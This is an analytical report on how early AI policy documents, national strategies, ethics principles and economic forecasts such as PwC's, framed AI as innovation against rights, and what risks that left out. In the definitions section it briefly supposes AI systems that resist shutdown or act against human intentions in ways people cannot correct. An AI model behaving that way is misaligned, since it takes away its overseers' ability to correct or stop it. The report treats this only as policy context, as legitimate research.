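# How the innovation-versus-rights framing shaped which AI risks early laws addressed

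## The early AI documents and their framing

Between 2016 and 2023, governments produced their first large body of policy on artificial intelligence (AI), including national strategies, statements of ethical principle, executive orders and, late in the period, binding rules. Much of it presented AI policy as a balance between economic gain (growth, investment and a lead over rival countries) and the protection of individuals from discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair decisions by machines. This is the innovation-versus-rights framing. The documents gave much less space to two other dangers: AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop, and the use of AI by criminals or states to cause mass harm. Researchers were already writing to the White House about keeping AI under control in 2016, so the gap needs explaining. The framing is one of several possible explanations.

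### What the documents were and whom they could bind

Finding a risk in one of these documents means little until it is clear what kind of document it is.

National strategies are the least binding of the early AI documents. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and called them a "hybrid of policy and discourse". Governments used them to allocate research money, list planned measures and set out a vision of the country's future. A government can rewrite or drop its strategy when it likes. A strategy may steer a ministry's budget, but it imposes no legal duties on companies.

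Ethics principles set out how developers and users of AI should behave. The best-known set is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's Recommendations are not legally binding, unlike its Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain. Governments that adhere to a Recommendation make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

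An executive order is a written directive from the US president. It has legal force only if it rests on powers that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021). A later president can generally revoke it. These orders mostly govern officials and agencies and affect private individuals only indirectly, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide, also titled *Executive Orders*.

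Statutes and the regulations that ministries issue under them bind companies and citizens directly. The European Union's AI Act is one such law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages from February 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report with recommendations to federal agencies, is a convenient starting point. Bareis and Katzenbach give the dates of the national strategies and the 2019 executive order.

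| Date | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White House report on the future of AI | Advisory report |
| July 2017 | China's development plan for a new generation of AI | Strategy |
| March 2018 | France's Villani report and President Macron's speech on AI | Strategy |
| November 2018 | Germany's national AI strategy | Strategy |
| February 2019 | US order on maintaining American leadership in AI | Executive order |
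| April 2019 | Guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI | Ethics principles |
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation, which the G20 leaders took up in June | Ethics principles |
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal for the AI Act | Draft statute |
| October 2022 | US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Ethics principles |
| March 2023 | UK white paper on AI regulation | Policy proposal |
| August 2023 | China's interim measures on generative AI take effect | Binding regulation |
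| October 2023 | US order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Executive order |

### Three families of risk

Rights harms are discrimination, privacy violations, and opaque or unfair decisions that affect identifiable people. Victims can, at least in principle, find out what happened and complain. In many countries, equal treatment and data protection laws already covered some of these harms before the first AI strategies were written.

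Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. Official definitions set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots) sets a lower threshold. The code's definition, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers cases where people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that resisted shutdown for one afternoon would seem to meet the code's definition but not the experts'. The experts judged, on evidence from before December 2025,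 that AI systems could not yet cause a full loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* maintained that judgement in August 2026, but recorded growing evidence of the component abilities.

Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The system does what a malicious user wants, so making models perfectly obedient would end the worry about control without reducing this risk. In 2025, several developers added extra safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

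### Frames, and one hiring tool under three of them

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of it. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though not every frame does all four. His example was American foreign news during the cold war. The problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that they were atheist aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

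In a hypothetical case, a logistics company buys software built on a general-purpose model to read job applications and rank the applicants. Three officials look at it.

| | As a growth opportunity | As a discrimination problem | As an instance of a technology that may escape control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Firms fill posts slowly while foreign rivals automate | Qualified women and disabled applicants sink down the list | The underlying model gains abilities that nobody has checked, and acts on them |
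| Cause | Compliance costs, scarce skills, scarce data | Past hiring decisions in the training data | Developers build stronger models faster than they learn to test and steer them |
| Moral judgement | Delay wastes prosperity | Unequal treatment is unjust | Risking everyone's safety is reckless |
| Remedy | Subsidies, training, trial sites with lighter rules | Audits, explanations, human review, a right to complain | Tests before release, tight security, the means to halt a model |

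Each official will draft a different law. The official who sees growth will want something close to the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 advice, which was to look for ways to lower regulatory barriers that raise costs or slow useful innovation, without harming safety or market fairness. The official who sees discrimination will regulate how the software is used, as the AI Act does. According to the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a tool that ranks candidates from their CVs is high-risk because it could rank people of a certain gender or people with disabilities lower. A tool that only schedules the interviews is not high-risk because it doesn't select anyone.

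An official who fears losing control of AI will care little about hiring. Her law will regulate the model and its developer, as *Article 55* of the AI Act does by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. This kind of law and a law on hiring can't replace each other. An audit that finds a hiring system's shortlists treat men and women alike doesn't show whether the underlying model would evade its developer's instructions, and an evaluator testing for that may never look at a shortlist.

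Entman argued that what a frame leaves out deserves as much attention as what it contains. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600), only 22 per cent did. These were individuals answering a question in one sitting, whereas officials who draft a law over several years, with lawyers and lobbyists involved, have many more chances to notice what the wording leaves out.

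Entman describes how American politicians argued hard before the 1991 Gulf War over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, while almost nobody in the political elite argued for negotiation. Their disagreement was real but stayed within a shared frame. The innovation-versus-rights framing may have worked similarly. Industry groups and civil liberties groups could fight over every clause of a bill and still share a view of AI policy that left out the risk of a model nobody can switch off.

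Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* applies Entman's four functions of framing to the AI strategies of 86 countries from 2017 to 2026. Its preliminary finding is that strategies typically combine several frames and most commonly emphasize building national capacity.

### Getting onto the agenda

Framing is how people present an issue, whereas agenda setting determines whether officials attend to it at all. The political agenda, the list of problems that officials take seriously at a given time, is short because ministers and civil servants have limited hours. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the politics are favourable. A problem that an office already handles has an advantage. Rights harms had this advantage in Washington, where the National Science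 and Technology Council described worries about justice, fairness and accountability in AI as the same ones that the administration had voiced in its 2014 report on big data.

A government document's risk agenda is the set of AI risks it treats as needing action. Governments also influence each other through policy diffusion. Under Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's definition, given in *Transnational diffusion*, this occurs when other countries' earlier choices systematically condition a government's own decisions through pressure, rivalry, learning or imitation.

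### Three kinds of absence

A risk can be missing from a risk agenda because nobody raised it, or because somebody raised it and the drafters set it aside. It can also appear in the text with no duty attached. Scoring schemes that work from finished texts tend not to distinguish all of these cases. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), for instance, grades policies on a scale that runs from no consideration of a type of risk, through a mention without detail and some guidelines, up to clear requirements. This scale captures a mention without a duty well, but it would give the same lowest grade to a risk that never came up and a risk that a committee debated for a year and then deleted.

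The easiest finding to establish is that a document mentions a risk without imposing a duty to address it, because most of the evidence is in the text. Readers can check whether it specifies who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, names problems of control, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and bias together, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Any duties have to come from the Act's articles. Ethics principles impose no legal duties at all, so the absence of one on loss of control reveals little. It is more informative to check whether the same document gave rights harms detailed instructions, a responsible body or a budget while giving the other risks only a sentence.

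Showing that drafters set a risk aside requires proof that it reached them, and consultation replies are often the best source. The White House asked for public comment in 2016, received 161 replies and published them in September, five weeks before its report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, excerpted some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford asked for research on, among other things, how to keep an algorithm from resisting human interference. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as resting on the idea that machines can become sentient. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged officials not to frame the discussion in alarming terms while nobody could quantify the risk. The Council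 then concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", though it recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. The excerpts show that loss of control was raised before the government set it aside, but not how often, because MIRI chose them for their bearing on safety.

Drafters usually drop a point without announcing it, so the finished text looks the same as if nobody had considered it. Only drafts, minutes and participants' accounts can show which happened. For the OECD text, the relevant records are those of the four meetings that a group of more than 50 experts held between September 2018 and February 2019, and of the committee session that approved a draft that March. For an American executive order, they are the comments that agencies exchange before the president signs, commonly over at least three drafts according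 to Richards, and the public seldom sees those comments. Participants' memories help, but knowing what AI did afterwards may affect how people recall a 2018 meeting. The OECD text now online refers to intentional misuse and to overriding systems that behave in undesired ways. The OECD lists both among its 2024 revisions, so a reader who mistakes this version for the 2019 text will date those concerns too early.

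The hardest conclusion to reach is that nobody raised a particular risk, because it rests on a search that found nothing. Where the papers are closed, the record does not settle whether anyone raised it.

Even a complete archive would not settle whether the framing caused the omission of certain risks. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience. Inferring a frame from a missing risk is even less reliable, because the state of the technology, lobbying or the limits of a legislature's powers could each explain the omission. In the 2016 White House report, the National Science and Technology Council held that AI with human-level ability across the board was at least decades away, and that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. A committee that had never thought in terms of innovation and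 rights could have reached the same judgements about timing and which measures work. Better evidence of the framing's influence would be a draft passage on loss of control with a drafter's note that the subject belonged in another document, or a consultation summary that sorted replies only under "innovation" or "rights" and had no category for other concerns.

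## National AI strategies, 2017–2021

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017. By December 2020, more than 30 other countries and regions had followed, according to the AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, put the total at 49 countries by the end of that year. Totals depend partly on what researchers count as a strategy. Faveri and Bhasin accepted any document that was only about AI and covered a whole country, so they included "action plans" but not digital strategies with a chapter on AI.

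Countries wrote many AI strategies for similar purposes within a few years, so comparing them can test whether the innovation-versus-rights framing was common, which no single document could show. If it was, most strategies should discuss both growth and rights, even in countries with very different politics, and dangers unrelated to either should rarely appear. Several groups of researchers have read the strategies systematically, but most were looking for economic aims, ethical principles or human rights, which limits what their results can show about other subjects.

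### A shared story about an unstoppable technology

Bareis and Katzenbach compared China, the United States, France and Germany using 14 documents. They included any text that a government had officially labelled an AI strategy between 2016 and 2020, provided it contained some measures for steering AI, and added one American text from 2021. The mix includes a defence strategy, a speech by President Macron, a web page and the summary of a White House summit with industry. They read all the documents closely without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes, and then worked out how those themes formed an argument. They support their interpretations with quotations and report no counts.

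Bareis and Katzenbach's main concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for a shared vision of a desirable future that ties a technology to a way of organising society. Governments can fund the futures they imagine. Suppose a ministry pictures a country of AI-run factories and funds laboratories for industrial robotics. Ten years later, the country has engineers who can build such factories, but few who can do anything else with AI. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that strategies can lock countries into a path in this way, and that politicians who make bold public promises then come under pressure to deliver.

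The four governments told very similar stories about AI. They said it was coming whatever anyone did. Chinese planners wrote that it would "profoundly change human society and life", and an American official listed it with earlier national triumphs in fields such as oil and medicine. The governments also argued that rivals were already investing, so a country that held back would lose prosperity and perhaps security, and they often quoted consultancies' economic forecasts in support. German officials warned that in digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Leaders then listed their hopes and fears and concluded that the moment called for leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call for leadership fits poorly with the claim that AI is inevitable, since it is hard to see what a leader can do about a force that nobody can stop.

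Portraying AI's arrival as inevitable affected which risks seemed like a government's business. Officials could still decide how fast to adopt AI, who would benefit, and how to protect people, but the strategies rarely considered whether developers should build a particular kind of system at all. They portrayed AI as beyond human control because its progress seemed unstoppable, not because a system might resist correction. Macron came closer to this second concern when he warned that democracies might succumb to an "Orwellian syndrome", with technology turning from an instrument of freedom into a form of control, but he was worried about technology controlling citizens, which is a concern about liberty.

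Countries wanted AI for different purposes. German officials concentrated on manufacturing and promised to protect each citizen's freedom of action. French officials wrote in humanist terms about early diagnosis, areas short of doctors and clean urban transport. The Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American companies and workers. China's 2017 plan included systems that would monitor public safety and "grasp group cognition and psychological changes". Governments could also treat rights as a reason to adopt AI faster, rather than as a reason for caution. The US Department of Defense's AI strategy listed challenges to societies "built upon individual freedoms" among the consequences of failing to adopt AI.

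The study covers four powerful countries, which can't represent the rest of the world, and another pair of readers might have grouped the themes differently. Bareis and Katzenbach also use the "apparently always imminent" arrival of general AI as an example of a myth, meaning a story whose social function is interesting whether or not it is true. Researchers who start from this idea will ask what talk of advanced AI does for politicians, but are less likely to ask whether any government had prepared for such systems.

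Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied 22 European strategies, interviewed three people and observed three drafting committees over six months for *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*. They found that drafters deliberately used emotion, attaching social values to AI, linking it to national identity and everyday life, and contrasting fear with hope to create urgency. Much of the urgency came from warnings about falling behind, so an anxious tone is poor evidence that a government was thinking about dangerous systems.

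### How much the strategies offered on rights

Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, and a policy centre at Stanford reviewed the strategies twice for their treatment of human rights. The first review covered more than two dozen strategies. Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren’t Yet Serious About AI’s Risk to Human Rights* (2020) reported that most governments acknowledged the risks, but very few committed to analysing them systematically, let alone reducing them.

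The second edition was larger. Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021), in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, examined the strategies of more than 30 states, plus those of the EU and the Nordic-Baltic region, all adopted before 1 March 2021. A majority mentioned human rights explicitly, usually in passing. Fewer mentioned any right in particular:

| Right | Strategies that mention it |
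|---|---|
| Privacy | 15 |
| Equality or non-discrimination | 14 |
| Effective remedy | 4 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and access to information | 3 |
| Work | 2 |

Privacy was the risk mentioned most often in national AI strategies, but it appeared in fewer than half of them. The larger difference between their treatment of innovation and rights was in detail. Governments could be quite specific about which research they would fund and how they would develop talent, but offer almost nothing on how they would protect rights. Finnish officials mentioned bleak predictions about jobs and, in the next sentence, suggested without evidence that these were unlikely to come true. The Indian government made precise commitments on privacy but none on biased algorithms, although it acknowledged that risk too.

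Denmark and the Netherlands were exceptions. The Danish government set out principles grounded in human rights and followed them with practical steps, including a data ethics council and clearer legal responsibility for AI. The Dutch government commissioned research on decision-making algorithms and on the privacy risks of facial recognition, and gave a completion date for the facial recognition research.

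These results complicate the idea that the strategies balanced innovation and rights, because most backed their economic aims with money and programmes but offered only a statement of intent on rights. They also mean that drafters who included no measures against loss of control were not necessarily neglecting that risk in particular, since most of them proposed few concrete measures even against discrimination.

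Bradley and colleagues offer several reasons why the strategies say little about human rights. Some governments give rights little priority in any field. Others may have feared that restrictions would undermine their economic or military aims, which is the innovation-versus-rights trade-off. Still others may not have known how to apply human rights to AI. Their interviewees added that some European governments treat rights as the foundation of all policy and see no need to spell them out, especially when EU documents already do. If so, European strategies mention rights less partly because their drafters took them for granted.

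In their AI strategies, Norway and Germany both stated a national ambition first, then rights as a condition on how to pursue it. The Norwegian government wanted the country to "lead the way in developing and using AI with respect for individual rights". The German government hoped to use AI to improve security, efficiency and sustainability "whilst also promoting social and cultural participation, freedom of action and self-determination". Neither statement has an obvious place for a danger to both the ambition and the rights, such as a system that nobody can switch off.

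In Singapore's strategy, by contrast, the government promised to study the "systemic risks and long-term impact of AI", and to involve sociologists, ethicists, economists and lawyers as well as engineers. That could cover loss of control, though the choice of disciplines and a reference to "societal implications" suggest that the drafters were mainly thinking of effects on society. Bradley and colleagues quote the passage as an example of an ethical or human-centred alternative to human rights. That classification is reasonable in a review of human rights, but readers who relied on it would not learn that a government had written about systemic risk.

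### One balance or two camps

Commentators often describe an American model built on innovation, a European model built on regulation and a Chinese model run by the state. If the strategies divided this way, with an innovation camp that ignored rights and a rights camp that distrusted innovation, it would be misleading to talk of one framing.

Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies and listed the goals, approaches and principles they found. They then reread every strategy to mark each item as present or absent, keeping the passage that justified the mark. Support for national research appeared in 71 strategies, the ethical use of AI in 68, and the goal of becoming an AI leader in 59. Only 23 included human rights as a goal, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation.

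The totals do not show which items occurred together, but they do set limits. Of the 74 strategies, 59 contain the leadership goal and 68 contain ethical use, so at least 53 must contain both (59 + 68 − 74). Most governments therefore wanted both, at least on paper. Only 15 strategies lack the leadership goal, so no more than 15 could have made human rights a goal without also aiming to lead.

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, tested the three-model account. They scored the text of 56 countries' latest strategies on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They combined these scores into two scales, one weighing ethics and regulation against growth and innovation, and the other measuring how much a text emphasizes delivery, such as better public services or data infrastructure. They then grouped countries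 with similar profiles.

The groups did not follow the usual blocs of countries. France and Germany were grouped with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. The United States was grouped with Brazil, Bangladesh, Italy, Sweden and Denmark, and China with India, Japan and Estonia. Denmark's placement is surprising because Bradley and colleagues had singled out the Danish strategy for its precise commitments on rights. The two teams may have read different documents, or the strategy may make precise commitments on rights but devote most of its pages to growth.

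Antoine and Chalmers's map covers recent strategies, so it can't settle how countries compared in 2018. For the United States they used the 2025 action plan, and they note that the shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on the map. Faveri and Bhasin's collection is closer to the period, with 46 of its 74 strategies dating from 2017 to 2021. There is also some evidence on the other side. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier study that applied topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together, to AI policies from China, the EU and the United States and found significant differences in priorities.

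Both findings can be true. Governments gave growth and ethics different weights, and the differences among the three largest powers matter to anyone who does business there. But most strategies included both in some form, and a country could shift its emphasis a long way from one to the other without getting any closer to addressing loss of control.

### Looking for catastrophic risks in the counts

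Reviews show that ethics guidelines, written by companies and research groups as well as governments, focus even more on rights harms. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Hagendorff compared 21 of the best-known guidelines, including those of the OECD and the EU's expert group. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. He counted a subject only if the guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, unless the whole text was very short, so the counts reflect more than passing mentions.

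Hagendorff also reported that none of the 21 documents in his sample discussed malevolent artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) or threats to humanity's existence. This is the closest these reviews come to a count of the most extreme risks. However, his sample included the 2016 White House report, in which officials discussed superintelligent AI before setting it aside, so it is safer to describe such discussion as rare than as absent.

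Hagendorff's explanations are useful because they offer alternatives to the framing explanation. He noticed that the most popular principles addressed problems for which engineers already had technical fixes or could see how to develop them. For example, a company can measure whether its software rejects more women than men, and by 2019 several large firms were offering tools for such checks. Drafters may have preferred problems they knew how to work on. Hagendorff also observed that many drafters came from computer science, and wrote that real experts generally found the idea of strong AI "rather absurd". If the drafters shared that opinion, they had a reason to leave out loss of control even if they were not balancing innovation against rights.

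How often a principle appears in AI guidelines also depends on who writes them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed documents that included texts from the French and Norwegian data protection authorities. Their job is to protect privacy, so a tally of principles will partly reflect how many such authorities chose to publish.

The study that comes closest to searching national strategies for loss-of-control risks covers Africa. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) assessed the strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and statements. It separated "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms, from "structural" ones, which include the concentration of power, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. All 14 strategies heavily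 emphasised development. The study rated attention to safety as low in six of them and found sustained engagement with structural risks largely absent throughout.

Iluobe and Selvan give no share for loss of control on its own. Nearly all these strategies also date from after 2021, since Bradley and colleagues had found only one comprehensive strategy in Africa, that of Mauritius. The pattern therefore outlasted the first wave of strategies. Iluobe and Selvan consider the obvious explanation that governments short of money for hospitals and electricity will put off dealing with risks that look distant. They think it has some merit but is incomplete, partly because technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize.

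None of these reviews counted how many national strategies mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse, so there is no percentage to report for either. The nearest categories are these:

| Review | Texts | Nearest to loss of control | Nearest to catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley and colleagues | Strategies of more than 30 states | None reported | None reported |
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national strategies | None reported | National security as a goal: 15 |
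| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 national strategies | None among the eight themes | None among the eight themes |
| Iluobe and Selvan | 14 African strategies | Structural risks: largely absent, no count | None reported |
| Hagendorff | 21 ethics guidelines | Human oversight, control or auditing: 12 | Military use, dual use or an arms race: 7 |

Even the numbers in the last two columns need careful interpretation. A guideline that calls for a person to review refused loans and one that calls for a way to halt a runaway system could both count as human oversight. A government can make national security a goal because it wants better weapons, without mentioning the risk of terrorists using AI to make weapons. A subject without its own category may still appear in the documents. Bucher and colleagues briefly mention that policy documents appeal to ideas such as superintelligence, but they don't record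 how many do so or whether any measures follow.

Some of the gaps come from how researchers build their categories. Faveri and Bhasin took theirs from the strategies themselves, which keeps the study close to its material but makes rare subjects easier to miss. If only two or three governments wrote about losing control of AI, the topic might never have become a category. They suggest that future studies add AI safety frameworks to the list, because governments give them more weight in newer strategies. Marking items as present or absent also counts a single sentence the same as a funded programme.

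The evidence also has gaps because of timing and language. Bradley and colleagues' coverage ends in March 2021, six months before the British government published a strategy with a passage on artificial general intelligence. They could not obtain authoritative English translations of four strategies, and Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 that were not in English.

Governments may also have addressed some dangers outside their AI strategies. Faveri and Bhasin suggest this as a reason so few strategies mention national security, and cite Canada, whose separate 2026 defence industrial strategy refers to AI throughout. A biological weapons office or cyber agency could likewise have been working on misuse while the ministry that wrote the AI strategy concentrated on growth and ethics. Counting words in the strategy would not capture that work.

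## Consultancy forecasts and readiness rankings

The governments that Bareis and Katzenbach studied often quoted consultancies' economic forecasts to support their AI plans. Consultancies could also help write a strategy, and a ministry might publish one partly to climb an international ranking, such as Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. A contract or an acknowledgements page can show that a consultancy worked on a strategy, but a quoted forecast shows only that officials found the number useful, perhaps after they had already chosen their plans. A rise in a ranking is even weaker evidence that the ranking influenced the strategy, because the government may have wanted the strategy for other reasons.

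Any of these routes could have narrowed a government's risk agenda. A forecast that omits accidents and misuse does not prompt the officials who start from it to consider either. How strong this effect could be depends partly on what the forecasts contained.

### How $15.7 trillion was calculated

In June 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC forecast that AI could make the world economy up to $15.7 trillion larger in 2030. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) sets out the method and describes the original forecast as "a clear and compelling case for AI investment and development". The firm was also using the research to advise its clients. That commercial interest helps explain which question the firm chose to ask, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

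PwC's headline figure of $15.7 trillion is the difference between two projections of world output in 2030, one without AI's contribution and one with it. World output was about $75 trillion in 2016, and PwC projected that population growth, investment and the usual pace of technical change would raise it to about $114 trillion by 2030, which implies growth of about 3 per cent a year. In the second projection, AI adds up to 13.8 per cent, raising the total to $129.7 trillion and the implied growth rate to about 4 per cent. Of the gain, $6.6 trillion comes from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from greater demand for improved products.

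To get the 13.8 per cent, PwC used a computable general equilibrium model. This is a large set of equations in which households, firms and governments in seven regions buy from and sell to one another, and prices adjust until supply matches demand. The modellers changed four inputs to represent AI and let the effects spread through the economy:

| Input | How the modellers estimated it |
|---|---|
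| Output per hour worked | The past link between productivity and technologies similar to AI, multiplied by expected AI use per worker |
| Variety of products | Scores for about 300 uses of AI, converted with a Deloitte study of what people pay for personalised goods |
| Quality of products | The same scores, converted using the judgement of the firm's own economists |
| Time saved | The same scores, converted into hours with the help of data from a sleep app |

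The productivity input depends on an elasticity, meaning the percentage rise in productivity that goes with a 1 per cent rise in the stock of AI technology. If the elasticity were 0.05, doubling the AI available to each worker would raise productivity by about 5 per cent. No statistics on AI use existed for this purpose, so PwC used broader categories of equipment that included AI. It also used Argentina to represent Latin America and, when estimating how many jobs machines would take over, South Korea to represent China.

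### Where harm appears in the model

The model does include workers who lose jobs to machines and suppliers of older products who lose income, but these losses come from successful automation. None of the four inputs represents a loss from an AI system that fails, or from a person who uses one to attack others.

PwC's estimates of how soon companies will adopt each use of AI drew on reviewers' judgements about regulation and the risk that a failure would pose to human lives and the environment. The model can therefore delay the adoption of a dangerous product, but it doesn't count the harm that product might cause. The scores for product quality also leave out harm. They range from 1, for a product that AI barely changes, to 5, for one such as a car that avoids accidents, with no score for a product that AI makes worse.

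PwC also tested how much the result depended on its assumptions:

| Scenario | Gain in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Main forecast | $15.7 trillion |
| Consumers benefit 35 per cent less from better quality | $15.2 trillion |
| Adoption starts late, then accelerates | $14.2 trillion |
| Adoption takes ten years longer | $11.2 trillion |

These tests vary the speed of adoption or the size of a benefit. The reasons given for slow adoption include union resistance and public rejection of AI products, so public caution is treated as an economic loss. If a government delayed a system until somebody had tested it, this table would show the delay only as a loss of up to $4.5 trillion.

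The omission has a reasonable defence. PwC covered only technologies that people had already conceived of and were likely to adopt by 2030. It left out later waves of AI because nobody could yet fully understand their costs or benefits, so the forecast excluded the gains from much more advanced systems as well as the dangers. It also held everything else constant, including trade policy and geopolitical shocks, as economists often do to isolate one effect. The total becomes misleading when a minister quotes it as the value of AI, because it estimates only upward pressure on output.

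Even a careful estimate of losses might have left the forecast's case for investment intact. If the modellers had included a 1 per cent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that cut world output by a tenth in 2030, the expected loss would have been about $130 billion, and the headline gain would have fallen only to about $15.6 trillion. A 5 per cent chance of losing half of all output would have removed more than $3 trillion, but in 2017 nobody had a sound basis for choosing that probability over one a hundred times smaller. Including the losses would at least have made the danger visible to officials, who could then have asked about it.

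### What the other forecasts counted

PwC compared its work with forecasts by the consultancy Accenture and the McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's research arm. It also described a Facebook-funded 2016 study by Analysis Group, an economics consultancy.

| Forecast | Headline result | Source of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | World output up to 14 per cent higher in 2030 | Productivity and better products |
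| Accenture | US output 35 per cent higher in 2035, with growth of 4.6 per cent a year instead of 2.6 | Automation, more effective labour and capital, and the spread of innovation |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 0.8 to 1.4 per cent added to growth over 50 years | Machines replacing labour |
| Analysis Group | $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion in total over ten years | Companies that make AI and industries that use it |

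The forecasts vary so widely that a government could have chosen from several impressive numbers or found a modest one. Analysis Group's upper figure, spread over ten years, averages $295 billion a year, which was less than 1 per cent of world output at the time. The results also depend on assumptions that are important to workers. Accenture assumed that employment would stay constant in the long term, and McKinsey assumed that people who lost their jobs to machines would find new ones and be as productive as in 2014.

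The regional results suited governments that already saw AI as a race. PwC expected AI to raise output by 26.1 per cent in China and 14.5 per cent in North America, with the two receiving nearly 70 per cent of the world's gains. PwC put India in a "rest of world" group, for which it assumed no AI adoption because it lacked data. India's forecast gains therefore came only from trade with countries that used AI. Indian officials could quote the $15.7 trillion figure as evidence that AI mattered, but it included no estimate of what AI would do in Indian factories or hospitals.

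### A ranking inside the forecast

Rankings and forecasts can reinforce each other. To estimate how quickly each region would adopt AI, PwC used the Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on 81 indicators, including measures of infrastructure, skills and the political environment. PwC assumed that a place with the top score had no barriers to adoption. If the top score were 78 and a region averaged 60, the region would take 1.3 times as long (78 ÷ 60) to adopt the same technology.

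The model therefore treated a higher place in an innovation ranking as a faster route to the gains from AI. The index stood in for possible barriers, including regulation. The modellers also listed consumer trust among the influences on adoption, so a safety rule could in principle help by making people more willing to buy AI products. But the model would not count the benefit of a rule that prevented a disaster without affecting sales.

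The same limit applies to any ranking that governments try to climb. Reducing a risk raises a country's score only if the indicators measure that risk. Most national strategies aimed at AI leadership, so many governments evidently cared about their relative position. But countries can compete without a ranking, so this does not show that rankings prompted that aim.

### Outside help with India's strategy

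Consultancies contributed to India's national AI strategy. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, thanked McKinsey, Accenture, Nvidia, Intel and IBM, among others, in the acknowledgements of its 2018 *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. It separately credited Accenture with a "special contribution" to the production of the report.

It is unclear how much that contribution mattered. "Production" could cover anything from drafting chapters to designing the pages, and an acknowledgement doesn't establish that anybody was paid. NITI Aayog also named four of its own staff for helping write the text. Accenture's involvement didn't start the process, because India's finance minister had already told NITI Aayog to establish a national AI programme in the 2018–19 budget speech, according to the OECD's catalogue entry on the strategy, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*.

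The strategy addresses rights, which suggests that consultancies did not steer it solely towards growth. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018), in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, welcomed the strategy and listed privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability among its subjects. The strategy's uneven commitments on rights resemble those in other countries' strategies, so they are difficult to attribute to Accenture.

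The strategy did leave out defence. A longer critique, the Centre for Internet and Society's *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, found this worrying because India was chairing the United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons that year. A division of work between ministries could explain the omission without any influence from a consultancy.

### Which came first

In Britain, the timing suggests that PwC's forecast was not the original cause. The government identified AI as a major opportunity in an industrial strategy paper in January 2017, and in March it announced an independent review of the AI industry, according to a UK government press release (2017). PwC published its forecast in June. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, the head of an AI company, published the review in October.

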